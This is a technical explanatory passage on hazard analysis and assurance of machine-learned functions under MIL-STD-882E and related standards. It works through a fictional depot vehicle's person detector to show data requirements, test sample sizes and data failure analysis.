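Nagy and Sivapragasam tested whether this procedure works for learned functions. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity funded the study while trying to develop AI policy before AI systems reached the fleet. The team invented a system so they could follow the analysis from the operating scenario down to the algorithms, and based its parts on real Navy research.

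In the scenario, two pickup trucks carry two walking robots part of the way to a recipient. The robots continue on foot, following GPS waypoints from a route planner that uses machine learning. Near the destination, a switch passes control of each robot to a neural network, which looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. The developers have many synthetic profiles and some real ones to train the network on, but the background clutter is all synthetic. The packages are dangerous, so giving one to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. A late robot can cause the same mishap, because the recipient will not wait for a second package, so the robot may give it to someone else.

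The study found no gap in how an FHA identifies a function's importance to safety. Analysts assign severity, SCC and SwCI to a learned function exactly as they would to any other software. This conclusion follows more from the definitions than from the robot example. The severity of a wrong delivery depends on what is in the package, and the SCC depends on whether anything else can stop the robot, regardless of how the developers produced the software. The example was a single fictional system, still under construction when the paper came out, and would be weak evidence on its own.

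Once a learned function is graded SwCI 1, the programme must analyse its code, which Nagy and Sivapragasam warn would likely be impossible. One example they give of this analysis is modified condition/decision coverage, in which engineers show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This suits the depot's brake controller, which might apply the brakes if the detector reports a person and the vehicle is moving. But the detector runs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so testing it on a few pictures could exercise nearly all of its code while showing very little about how well it detects people.

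Testing every possible input is also impractical. According to the study, it is possible in theory for some designs, but the computing time makes it almost impossible even for small systems. Even a picture of 10 by 10 dots, each either black or white, can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore advise designers to reduce the software's control until it reaches SCC 3. They consider this the safest category available to a function that could cause a catastrophe and either controls safety-significant hardware or supplies safety-critical information. Such a function is rated SwCI 2 in this category, and code analysis is no longer required.

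The team must still analyse the architecture and design, though, and it is unclear how much easier that is. In the slides for the study, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) ask what it would mean to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. For the depot detector, engineers could check that the network receives pictures at the right size and rate, but the diagram of its layers would not show which postures it recognises. Moving to SwCI 2 removes the task least likely to succeed, but the team still has to find a useful way to do the others.

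### Three questions to add to the FHA

The study makes six recommendations, three for the FHA and three for the subsystem hazard analysis. The FHA recommendations add three columns to the FHA table, where analysts record whether the function is learned, whether it needs to be learned, and whether it needs to be autonomous.

To answer the first question, analysts calculate an "AI Type" score. The function gets one point if its developers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, rather than from an equation that accurately represents the physics. It gets another if they build it from samples of a larger population. A score of 1 or 2 makes it an AI Type function. The analysts then name the algorithm, and if it is a deep neural network, they ask whether there are enough data to train it and whether anyone considered an older, simpler method. The depot detector scores 1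 because its training pictures are a sample of everything the camera could see, and it would score 2 if the company added computer-generated pictures.

The score covers much more than machine learning. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a later paper about what to ask of contractors, gives the example of an algorithm that calculates a time from an average speed instead of the actual speeds. A programmer could write that algorithm in one line. By the same rule, the depot's brake controller would score a point if its table of stopping distances came from a few dozen trial stops. The score is therefore more useful for prompting questions about where the numbers came from than for defining AI, and a score of 2 is not necessarily more worrying than a score of 1.

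For the second question, the analysts consider whether ordinary code could do the job. Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that if developers already know every input and output, they have no reason to use machine learning. They also suggest checking whether the inputs divide into groups that ordinary code could handle. For example, if people can enter one of the depot's lanes only through a single door, a switch on the door could stop the vehicle whenever it opens, and only the open lanes would need the detector. The company might also find that a slower vehicle that stops for any obstacle needs no detector. That vehicle would sometimes stop for stray cardboard, but the company would not need any training pictures.

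The third question is why the function must act without supervision. The analysts document whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If neither could, they describe the function's weaknesses, including its expected success rate, where its training data come from, whether there are enough data and how well the data represent the conditions of use. They also record whether an outsider will review the training, validation and test sets.

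The 2021 study calls for this account of the data only when the design cannot provide checks, while Nagy's 2022 paper calls for it when checks "are limited". The later wording is better for the depot because a laser scanner that nobody has shown to work in heavy rain is a limited check. Under the 2021 wording, the company could argue that it has a check and so need not describe its pictures.

### Whether AI needs its own grade

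The draft MIL-STD-882F included an AI criticality index and a matrix category, whose names suggest counterparts to the SwCI and the SCC. Both were unfinished when Green described them in October 2023, and the level of rigor for AI also needed work. Green does not say how the index would have graded anything, so it is unclear whether it would have changed the grade of a detector like the depot's or only the tasks attached to that grade. The draft never became a standard, so the SwCI still applies.

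The Navy study gives a reason to change the tasks but not the grade. A separate grade would make sense only if grading by severity and control left some dangerous learned functions with too little scrutiny. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, argues that this happens in road vehicles.

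Carmakers use two standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver can avoid harm). These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D (the most demanding), or the label "quality management" (QM) if the standard assigns no integrity level.

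ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards caused by functions that work as designed but still aren't good enough, and by foreseeable misuse. A detector that doesn't recognise a crouching worker would be a SOTIF problem.

Abbaspour and colleagues consider a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Software that interprets the sensor data helps to decide whether the car is on one. In one scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the software places it on the motorway. The car offers the hands-off feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate severity and controllability at 2 out of 3, and exposure at 2 out of 4. ISO 26262 classifies that combination as QM. They also note that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

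The paper's SOTIF assessment gives the same ratings for severity and controllability but does not rate exposure. Both ratings are above zero, so the engineers must assess the remaining risk, even though the hazard received no integrity level, partly because the situation is uncommon. The paper words this test sometimes with "and" and sometimes with "or", but the hazard meets it either way. The example shows how such a hazard could be missed, but not how often this happens or how dangerous it is, because the paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high.

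The argument applies only partly to MIL-STD-882E. The SwCI has no exposure rating, so a function cannot get a lower index because the dangerous situation is rare. The closest equivalent to QM is SwCI 5, which is only for software that neither controls anything safety-significant nor supplies safety-significant information. For example, the depot company might add a small model that judges from the camera picture whether the rain is too heavy for the vehicle to go outdoors. This model would not qualify for SwCI 5 because it supplies safety-significant information. If it wrongly reports light rain, the vehicle will drive into conditions that the detector's training pictures may not cover. An analyst might still mark it as SwCI 5 because it doesn't control the brakes.

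The SOTIF idea is more useful as a warning about what the LOR tasks can miss. The Department of Defense says that completing these tasks increases confidence that software will perform as specified. But a detector could meet its specification and still miss crouching workers if nobody specified that it must detect them. An AI criticality index would not correct that omission. The team would have to find the missing condition and add it to the requirements.

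### Fourteen tasks for a learned function

To address the problem with the code analysis, Nagy developed a list of tasks for learned functions over two years, using the same fictional robots. The 2022 paper explains the tasks that apply to requirements, and Nagy's slides of the same title list all fourteen. The slides group the tasks into five stages: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), algorithm code (4), and test and evaluation (5). In the table, an attribute is a piece of information that the algorithm learns from, such as a speed or a feature of a face.

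| Task | What the team does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AI function type | Scores the function for approximations and samples | 1 |
| 2 Need for AI | Justifies a learned algorithm over ordinary code | 1 |
| 3 Need for autonomy | Justifies how far the function acts without supervision | 1 |
| 4 Development practice | Discusses set questions on data, faulty inputs and human control | 1, 2, 5 |
| 5 Training set alignment test | Ranks the attributes by importance and compares the ranking with how often they occur in the training set | 1, 2, 4 |
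| 6 Attribute ratios | Groups attributes as primary, secondary or tertiary, and considers which will be available in use | 1, 2, 4 |
| 7 Data generation practice | Discusses whether the data are good enough, plentiful enough and realistically noisy | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 k-fold variation | Sets aside randomly chosen test data before any developer uses them | 1, 5 |
| 9 Missing and sparse data tables | States the expected amount of data for each class, the balance between classes, and the success rate when attributes are missing | 1, 3, 5 |
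| 10 Confusion matrix | Counts which classes the algorithm mistakes for which | 3, 5 |
| 11 Curve analysis | Measures how well the algorithm separates classes as the decision threshold changes | 3, 4, 5 |
| 12 Bias and variance | Balances fit to the training set against performance on test data | 3 |
| 13 Subsystem hazard analysis format | Records hazards inside the subsystem in a set form | 3, 4, 5 |
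| 14 Algorithm practice | Discusses set questions on the chosen algorithm | 3, 4, 5 |

Nine of the tasks begin at the requirements stage, and tasks 5 to 9 concern the training or test data. Nagy wants the contractor to present the results of these nine in an AI Development Plan, which the contract would require. A programme that followed this advice would discuss its data before it had an algorithm.

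The alignment test shows what such a discussion could produce. Experts rank the attributes that matter most in use, the team ranks the same attributes by how often they occur in the training set, and the agreement between the two rankings gives a score out of 10. Nagy's example has 17 attributes and scores 8.3. He suggests that a score above 5, or even 7.5, might be reasonable to expect, but offers no evidence for either threshold. The method also suits tables better than pictures, since someone would first have to label each depot picture for posture, light and clothing. Even so, if the depot team ranked crouching near the top for importance and found it near the bottom for frequency, it would have discovered the gap without training a model.

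The slides also define five levels of confidence. Level 1 uses all five stages, level 2 drops the code stage, level 3 also drops algorithm design, and level 4 keeps only requirements and testing. Level 5 keeps tasks 1 to 4 at the requirements stage. Levels 1 to 4 closely follow the pattern of the SwCI table, so a programme would presumably match level 2 to SwCI 2.

That match could leave a gap. At level 2, the team performs tasks 5 to 7 only during requirements and architecture, when it may not yet have the finished training set, and skips the later stage at which it would repeat them. If the depot company reaches SwCI 2, it should still repeat those three tasks once the pictures have arrived. Otherwise it may never check that the pictures match its plan for the data.

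Most of the tasks are questions to discuss and document, and a contractor could answer them all and still train a poor detector. Nobody appears to have shown that the tasks reduce mishaps. But they do direct effort towards the data and the test results, where engineers are more likely to find a missing posture than in the code.

### What the laser scanner would have to do

The depot company now proposes to add an independent laser scanner that also stops the vehicle. The team wants to move the detector from SCC 1 to SCC 3, which would change its index from SwCI 1 to SwCI 2. The severity stays catastrophic, because a collision could still kill. The claim holds only if all of the following are true:

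- The scanner works in every hazardous condition the team has listed, including a person crouching at night and a person in an outdoor lane in heavy rain.
- It stops the vehicle by itself and in time. A scanner that only sounds an alarm doesn't count.
- The detector cannot overrule it. If the software ignores the scanner whenever the detector finds the lane clear, the scanner is useless in exactly the cases where the company needs it.
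- The vehicle detects a fault in the scanner, announces it and stops, so that it never runs for a week on the detector alone.
- The scanner does not fail for the same reasons as the detector, which the team has to establish in the system hazard analysis.
- A false report from the detector cannot seriously injure anyone. A second device that stops the vehicle offers no protection against an unnecessary stop. If a loose load could fall and permanently disable someone, that failure mode would be critical, the software would still be in SCC 1 for it, and the index would remain SwCI 1.

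Even then, a strict reviewer could refuse SCC 3. The category requires "mechanisms" in the plural, and several of them for software that only supplies information, but the company has one scanner. The company's best argument is that the detector in effect commands the vehicle to keep moving, and that the scanner is the control entity that must agree before the vehicle does so. This is a reasonable reading, but the standard does not define "control entity". If the reviewer decides that the scanner only partly mitigates the hazard, the detector falls into SCC 2. A catastrophic function in SCC 2 is still SwCI 1, so the team would still have to do the code analysis, even though the scanner would make the depot safer. The team should settle the category with the reviewer before planning its work around SwCI 2.

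The scanner needs a grade too, since the standard treats any item that controls a catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. It would be safer to grade the scanner as though the detector did not exist, which means SwCI 1. Giving it SCC 3 too would mean counting the detector as its backup, and the team doesn't yet know how often the detector misses people. If the scanner runs a short conventional program that stops the vehicle when an object is too close, engineers can analyse that code line by line, provided the manufacturer agrees to release it.

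## Requirements hazard analysis: from a hazard to a data requirement

The functional hazard analysis established that failing to detect a person could be fatal, and the company has proposed a laser scanner as a second safeguard. The requirements hazard analysis (RHA) turns the hazard and the proposed safeguard into requirements with tests. Because the detector's behavior comes from the pictures it is trained on rather than from lines of code, the RHA has to include requirements on data.

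### The chain from hazard to test

The table follows one hazard through the depot's RHA. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

| Link | Entry in the depot RHA | Evidence the entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle is moving towards a person and no signal has reached the brakes | The PHA and FHA records, with a severity of 1 |
| System safety requirement | The detector and scanner both fail to react to a person in no more than 1 in 1,000,000 encounters | A count of encounters, and a signed decision that the rate is tolerable |
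| Requirement on the learned function | In every listed condition, the detector misses no more than 1 person in 1,000 | The scanner's measured failure rate, and an argument that the two devices fail independently |
| Data requirement | The training and test sets include people crouching at night, seen from the height of the vehicle's camera; the test set has at least 2,995 such encounters | Metadata for every picture, and a sample that somebody has checked by eye |
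| Verification | The detector misses nobody in those test encounters | A test report that names the version of the model and of the test set |

The system requirement starts from the failure rate the company will tolerate. Here that is one uncaught miss in 100 years, where an uncaught miss is an encounter in which neither the detector nor the scanner reacts to a person. At 10,000 encounters a year, this allows one uncaught miss in 1,000,000 encounters. If the vehicle actually has 20,000 encounters a year, the same tolerance allows only one in 2,000,000.

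Level E, improbable, on the risk matrix concerns the whole life of the vehicle, not a single encounter. At a rate of one uncaught miss in a million encounters, a vehicle with 200,000 encounters over 20 years of service would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one uncaught miss. Some of the people missed would step aside in time, but the requirement alone doesn't justify entering the hazard as improbable.

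The team then divides the tolerable rate of one in a million between the two safeguards. The scanner fails to stop the vehicle in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the devices fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates, so the detector may miss 1 person in 1,000. The analysts test whether the failures are independent in the system hazard analysis. In the worst case, where the scanner fails whenever the detector does, the detector would have to meet the one-in-a-million rate by itself.

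The requirement also has to define a miss. The depot team counts a miss whenever the detector gives no correct report while the vehicle still has room to stop. To calculate the stopping distance, the team needs the vehicle's top speed and its braking performance on a wet floor with a full load.

Such a requirement holds only under stated conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) expresses this as a contract in which the learned component must meet a quantitative performance requirement as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. At the depot, the assumptions might be a clean lens and a camera at the tested height. Each assumption needs its own requirement. For example, someone must clean the lens, and a safeguard must stop the vehicle if the lens hasn't been cleaned.

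The step from the detector to its data is the weakest in the derivation. Engineers can calculate how many test encounters they need to check a miss rate, but they have no comparable way to calculate which training pictures will achieve it. Requiring training pictures of people crouching at night removes one known reason for failure but doesn't ensure success.

### The traffic-sign example from road vehicles

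Carmakers have a published specification for this work, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to software that recognises stop signs for a self-driving vehicle, following the same pattern as the depot example. The safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the engineers use the number of signs on those miles to calculate the permissible miss rate per sign.

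They also consider speed, braking and how many camera frames the vehicle needs before it can decide to stop. The resulting safety requirement is that the software must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and keep position errors within 1.2 metres.

The engineers then restate all three in developers' terms. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and how well the box that the software draws fits each sign. A second requirement applies the score at listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

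The depot team should hesitate before copying either number. If each sign were in view for the same time, a detector could meet the 95 per cent requirement by recognising 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never recognising the other one. In the combined score, better boxes or fewer false alarms can make up for extra misses. Hawkins recognises that the engineers must justify this trade-off. Separate limits would be simpler at the depot, where a miss is catastrophic and a false report is marginal.

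The data requirements come next. The table shows how the use case checks each one and what remains uncertain.

| Data requirement | Check in the use case | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures represent those from the vehicle's camera | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the height and angle match |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't apply in the UK | Which UK signs have no picture, because they never appear in Germany |
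| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains the labellers and inspects a random sample | How many errors the sample may contain before the set fails |
| Each UK sign has an equal number of samples | Warnings about particular wildlife are scarce, so the team merges them into one class; it also drops surplus speed limit signs | Whether a merged class satisfies a requirement about each sign |
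| Samples cover each viable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage | The team finds too little heavy rain and adds synthetic pictures | Whether the software reacts to synthetic rain as it would to real rain |

For the last requirement, the listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With the 43 classes of sign in the German collection, that makes 74,304 cases, but the collection has only about 52,000 pictures. Some combinations may not be viable, and the example is deliberately simplified. Still, a requirement to cover "each viable combination" can be checked only if someone writes down which combinations are viable and how many pictures each needs.

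### How York and European aviation guidance differ

The University of York's AMLAS method, a procedure for building a safety argument for machine learning, also derives data requirements from the safety requirements on the learned component. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), AMLAS covers the relevance, balance and completeness of the data, and calls for a report justifying that the data requirements are sufficient. At the depot, that report would explain why the team chose the conditions on its list and left others out. The use case has no equally distinct step for justifying its data requirements, and its merged wildlife class would have benefited from one.

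Hawkins's use case sorts data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, as AMLAS does, but Hawkins works at York, so the resemblance is not independent support for either. ISO's August 2024 draft adds a safety analysis of the data set, which comes before the data set requirements. Hawkins reports that those requirements must address any shortcoming in the data that could violate a safety requirement. An engineer therefore works both down from the hazard and up from the faults that data can have. The next section covers the work from the data upwards.

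The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail about the data. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for a company seeking approval. The company first describes the conditions for the whole system, then the parameters for the learned component. These parameters can include properties of the sensor, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or the blur that vibration causes. EASA reserves the term ODD for the component's conditions, whereas the depot team uses it for the vehicle's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out processes for specifying both the system's conditions and the component's parameters.

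The company uses these parameters to write data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin, protection against corruption, completeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing each parameter into ranges, which splits the operating conditions into cells, and counting the examples in each cell. The depot team could do this with a spreadsheet, where an empty cell for "crouching, night, outdoor lane" would show that the data has no examples of that combination. EASA warns that counting is only one of several methods and that most cases need extensive expert judgement, partly because nobody can list every possible background in a picture.

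Neither Hawkins nor EASA sets a minimum number of examples per condition. The depot team can take the layout of its chain from the traffic-sign example, the written justification from AMLAS and the list of data properties from EASA, but it has to work out the minimum numbers itself.

The aviation guidance is also limited in scope, because Issue 02 covers only systems that assist or cooperate with a person, and a driverless vehicle does neither. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03 that extends to operations with no human user present, and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA has separately proposed rules on AI trustworthiness. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for individual areas of aviation.

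The industry standard that would support this guidance is still a draft. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they were working through about 1,800 comments in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. They missed that date, and June workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-related systems, gave the end of 2026 instead. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

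The draft's first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and it excludes functions at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. The FHA still determines a function's level. A detector that was the only protection against a fatal collision would probably fall outside the standard even after its publication.

American practice is even less settled. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration agrees on the evidence case by case. An early example was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the operating conditions, the data sets, how it collected and prepared them, and the test results. The agreement is a useful precedent for what to submit, but it covers a function whose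 advice the pilot can ignore.

### Requirements on metadata

To check that its data cover a condition, a team needs to know which pictures show that condition. Nobody can reliably tell from a dark picture whether it was taken at night or underexposed. The depot team therefore writes requirements for the metadata as well as the pictures.

| Metadata | Use at the depot |
|---|---|
| Place: the lane, and whether it is indoors | Shows which lanes have no pictures |
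| Light: measured brightness, lamps and direction of the sun | Separates night from low sun and from a dark indoor lane at noon |
| Sensor: camera model, height, angle and settings | Keeps overhead views from counting as views from the vehicle |
| Labeller: who drew and checked each box, and under which instructions | Lets the team find every picture that a mistaken labeller or instruction affected |
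| Person: a code for the individual, posture, and how much freight hides | Shows whether 3,000 pictures of crouching people show 300 people or three |
| Encounter: a number shared by all frames from one occasion | Lets the team count encounters, and keep each one within a single data set |

The last two rows go beyond the usual list, but the test calculations depend on them. EASA says that for safety-related uses the test set should share no data points with the training or validation set. This rule is too weak for video if each frame counts as a data point. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a detector trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. The depot team should keep all the frames from an encounter in the same set, and preferably all the pictures of each person.

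The camera crew must record place, light and sensor settings when it takes each picture, because no one can reconstruct them all later. Labellers can add posture and obscuration afterwards. A sensible requirement would exclude pictures with missing entries from coverage, which gives a supplier a reason to complete them. Someone also needs to check a sample of entries against the pictures, because a crew could fill every row by copying "night, outdoor lane" without looking at the actual conditions.

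Codes for individuals may make the records personal data. EASA reminds applicants that such data need special protection, so the company should decide before filming begins how it will store the codes.

### How many test encounters

Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of the people it encounters. The chance that it detects one person is 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it detects all *n* people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

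The team wants a test that a detector at the limit would rarely pass by luck. It sets that chance at 5 per cent and solves for *n*:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, the result is 2,994.2, which the team rounds up to 2,995. If the detector misses nobody in 2,995 independent encounters, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time, not that this detector has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

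The depot team applies the test to six conditions: daylight, night, rain, low sun, a person crouching at night, and a person partly hidden by freight. Each condition needs 2,995 encounters, which makes 17,970 in total if each encounter counts towards only one condition. The team must therefore decide before the test how to assign encounters that fit several conditions, such as a person crouching in the rain at night. Running six tests does not require a stricter threshold for each, because a detector that is too weak in any one condition still has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all six.

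However, good detectors often fail this test. One that misses only 1 person in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 74 per cent chance of no misses in one condition and only a 17 per cent chance of none in all six. The team could instead allow one miss per condition and test 4,742 encounters in each, which gives the same confidence. This raises the good detector's chance of passing all six to about 60 per cent, but also raises the total to 28,452 encounters.

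The team has to make this choice before the test. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then adds encounters until the results look acceptable, the 95 per cent figure no longer applies. EASA gives similar advice about checking whether data are representative. Applicants should set the requirements for a method first, so that they don't justify the result afterwards.

### Why the average is not enough

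One test of 2,995 encounters in their natural proportions would be much cheaper than six. Suppose that crouching at night makes up 1 per cent of encounters, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of those people but only 0.04 per cent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is:

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0004 = 0.000896

This is about 0.09 per cent, just under the limit of 0.1 per cent. In a year, the detector would miss five of the 100 people crouching at night and about four of the other 9,900. Someone crouching at night would be 125 times as likely to be missed as anyone else, a difference that can't be seen from the average alone.

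This detector meets the system requirement, which is itself an average, but only by a thin margin. With an independent scanner, about nine detector misses a year lead to one uncaught miss in roughly 112 years. If the night shift grew a little and people crouched in front of the vehicle 130 times a year instead of 100, the overall miss rate would exceed the limit without any change in the detector. The scanner's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is also an average, and the scanner may have more trouble detecting low shapes too.

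Setting a limit for each condition avoids the dependence on shift patterns. If the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 in every condition, its average cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, whatever the mix of conditions. Separate limits also protect the people who do the awkward jobs, such as checking tyres in the dark.

A mixed test could also miss the fault. About 30 of its 2,995 encounters would involve someone crouching at night, and a detector that misses 5 per cent of such people would still have about a one-in-five chance of detecting all 30.

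At 100 natural encounters a year, the company would need about 30 years to film 2,995 people crouching at night for the separate tests, so it would have to stage most of the encounters. The cost of staging is part of the decision about what data to acquire. Staged encounters may also be unrealistic, since people who know they are being filmed may crouch in the open and face the camera.

The list of conditions also cannot grow indefinitely. Testing the 1,728 combinations in the traffic-sign example to the depot's standard would take more than five million encounters. The team has to choose conditions according to the harm that a gap could cause, and the result for each condition is still an average. In the "crouching at night" condition, for example, the detector may do well under a lamp and badly between two lamps.

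### What the count does not cover

The figure of 2,995 applies to the test set and can't be used to work out how many training pictures the detector needs. One developer might reach the required miss rate with 500 training encounters of people crouching at night, while another fails with 50,000 because the labels are poor. Statistical theory gives bounds on how far performance in use can fall below performance in training. But EASA notes that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose to help unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It points to bounds from testing as an alternative, though these require a large test set.

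Developers can get a rough idea of whether more pictures would help by training on half the pictures, then on all of them, and comparing the miss rates on the validation set. If the rate is still falling, more pictures of the same kind may help. If it has levelled off above the limit, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the labels or the camera. An RHA can therefore give the amount of training data for each condition as a provisional estimate, but it should give a firm amount of test data.

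The formula also requires independent encounters, which are easy to confuse with video frames. A camera that records 30 frames a second and sees a person for three seconds produces 90 frames. Thirty-four such encounters give 3,060 frames, which would be enough for the test if the frames were independent. But if the detector misses a person in dark overalls against a dark trailer in one frame, it will probably miss them in most of the 90, and if it detects them, the other frames add little evidence. Thirty-four encounters without a miss show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 8.4 per cent, which is 84 times the limit.

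Separate encounters can be too alike as well. If 20 actors crouch 150 times each in the same lane, the test has 3,000 encounters but only 20 people and one background. The equivalent number of independent encounters depends on what makes the detector fail, so no simple formula gives it. The data requirement should therefore set minimum numbers of people, lanes and nights, and limit how many encounters any one person can supply.

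### Keeping the trace in both directions

Hawkins lists traceability between data set requirements and safety requirements among the obligations in ISO/PAS 8800. At the depot, each entry in the RHA has an identifier and records the entry above it and the entries below it. Each test encounter carries the identifier of the data requirement it serves.

An analyst follows the trace down from the hazard to look for a test. If the detector is required to detect a person partly hidden by freight, but no data requirement covers such people, the test set may contain none, and the company will find out after training. The team should close these gaps before the Preliminary Design Review.

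To trace upwards, the analyst starts with a picture, a label rule or a processing step and looks for the hazard that led to it. Some will not trace back to any hazard. Suppose a data scientist halves the resolution of the pictures so that the detector runs faster. A crouching person 15 metres away may shrink to a few dark pixels, yet no hazard in the RHA led to the change. EASA calls this kind of requirement a derived requirement, meaning one that engineers cannot always trace to a higher-level requirement. It expects the applicant to pass every derived requirement to the people doing the safety assessment and to determine its effect. At the depot, they would check whether the detector can still report the person in time for the vehicle to stop.

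Test results must also feed back into the earlier steps of the analysis. If the detector misses three people in the crouching-at-night test, the metadata may show that all three were in the same unlit lane. The developers can add training pictures from that lane and test again, but EASA warns that repeating the test this way may invalidate the test set, in which case the company would need another 2,995 encounters.

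The alternative is to change a higher-level requirement. In the traffic-sign example, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 only up to a certain level of artificial haze, and Hawkins suggests this result could lead to a limit on the fog in which the vehicle may operate. The depot company could similarly keep the vehicle out of the unlit lane after dark. That restriction would be a new system requirement with its own test, because the vehicle must detect which lane it is in and whether the lamps are on.

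## Finding the hazards of missing or wrong data

The depot team wrote its data requirements by working down from the collision hazard. Any condition the team forgot has no requirement, and a mistake such as a wrong label can enter the data even if the requirements are complete. In a data hazard assessment, the analyst works upwards instead, starting with something that could be missing or wrong in the data and working out what it would do to the detector, the vehicle and the person in the lane. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

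### A failure analysis for data

Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert (2023) proposed this assessment in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems*, an issue of the Journal of System Safety. They work for the US Army's aviation and missile centre and a contractor, and wrote with airborne software in mind. They argue that a learned function lacks much of the assurance that detailed requirements and traceable code normally provide, and that assurance of the data must make up for some of the loss.

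They suggest failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have long used on hardware. For a pump, an engineer lists the parts, notes how each could fail, and traces the effects of each failure up through the system, for example from a worn seal to a leak to a loss of pressure. In a data FMEA, the parts are attributes (such as a person's posture), sources (a camera, a site or a supplier), and samples (individual pictures or recordings).

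The analyst needs three inputs:

- The system's functional hazard analysis, which gives the severity of each failure. At the depot, a missing report of a person is catastrophic.
- The data requirements, which state what the set should contain.
- The plan for data sources, which may include a designed experiment showing which data the developers need and why.

The output is a table of data faults and their effects, which the analyst can condense into a summary. Engineers then compare the actual data set with the table. If they find a gap, they can fill it with synthetic data or write a new requirement for another part of the subsystem. The developer records any remaining gap and reports it to the certification authority. The depot company has no such authority to report to, so it would enter the gap in the hazard tracking system and ask whoever accepts the risk for a decision.

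### Before anyone chooses a source

Carter and colleagues place the assessment before anyone identifies or collects data sources, so that it can steer collection towards the attributes that matter most for safety. If the depot's camera crew has only four nights to film, it should know beforehand to film people crouching between trailers rather than empty lanes. Carter and colleagues also note that changing a data set later can be costly.

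This rule doesn't quite fit the list of inputs, because one of them is the plan that identifies the sources. The simplest solution is to do the work in several passes. Before any plan exists, the analysts can use the functional hazard analysis and the operational design domain to list the conditions whose absence from the data would be dangerous. This is the part that has to come early, because it affects how the company spends its money. Once the plan names a site, a camera and a labelling contractor, the analysts can look for faults in those sources. They can't find a damaged file or a misplaced label until the first pictures arrive.

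The early list also makes up for a weakness in counting examples. Carter and colleagues observe that most of the techniques then under consideration compared the number of examples of each attribute with an expected number, but did not account for the safety consequences of a shortage. Suppose the depot's pictures include no wet cardboard and nobody crouching at night. Both counts are zero, but failing to recognise the cardboard would probably cause only an unnecessary stop, whereas failing to recognise the person could kill them.

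A data set can also match how often each case occurs at the depot and still leave the detector weak on rare cases, such as a person crouching at night. Counting is necessary, but someone must first decide which cases to count and how many of each the set needs.

### A checklist of visual hazards

An analyst who starts with an empty table will tend to write down the first faults that come to mind. Carter and colleagues give CV-HAZOP as a more systematic example. It is a public checklist of conditions that make images difficult for computer vision, and it applies the process industry's method of prompts to the way a camera system obtains information.

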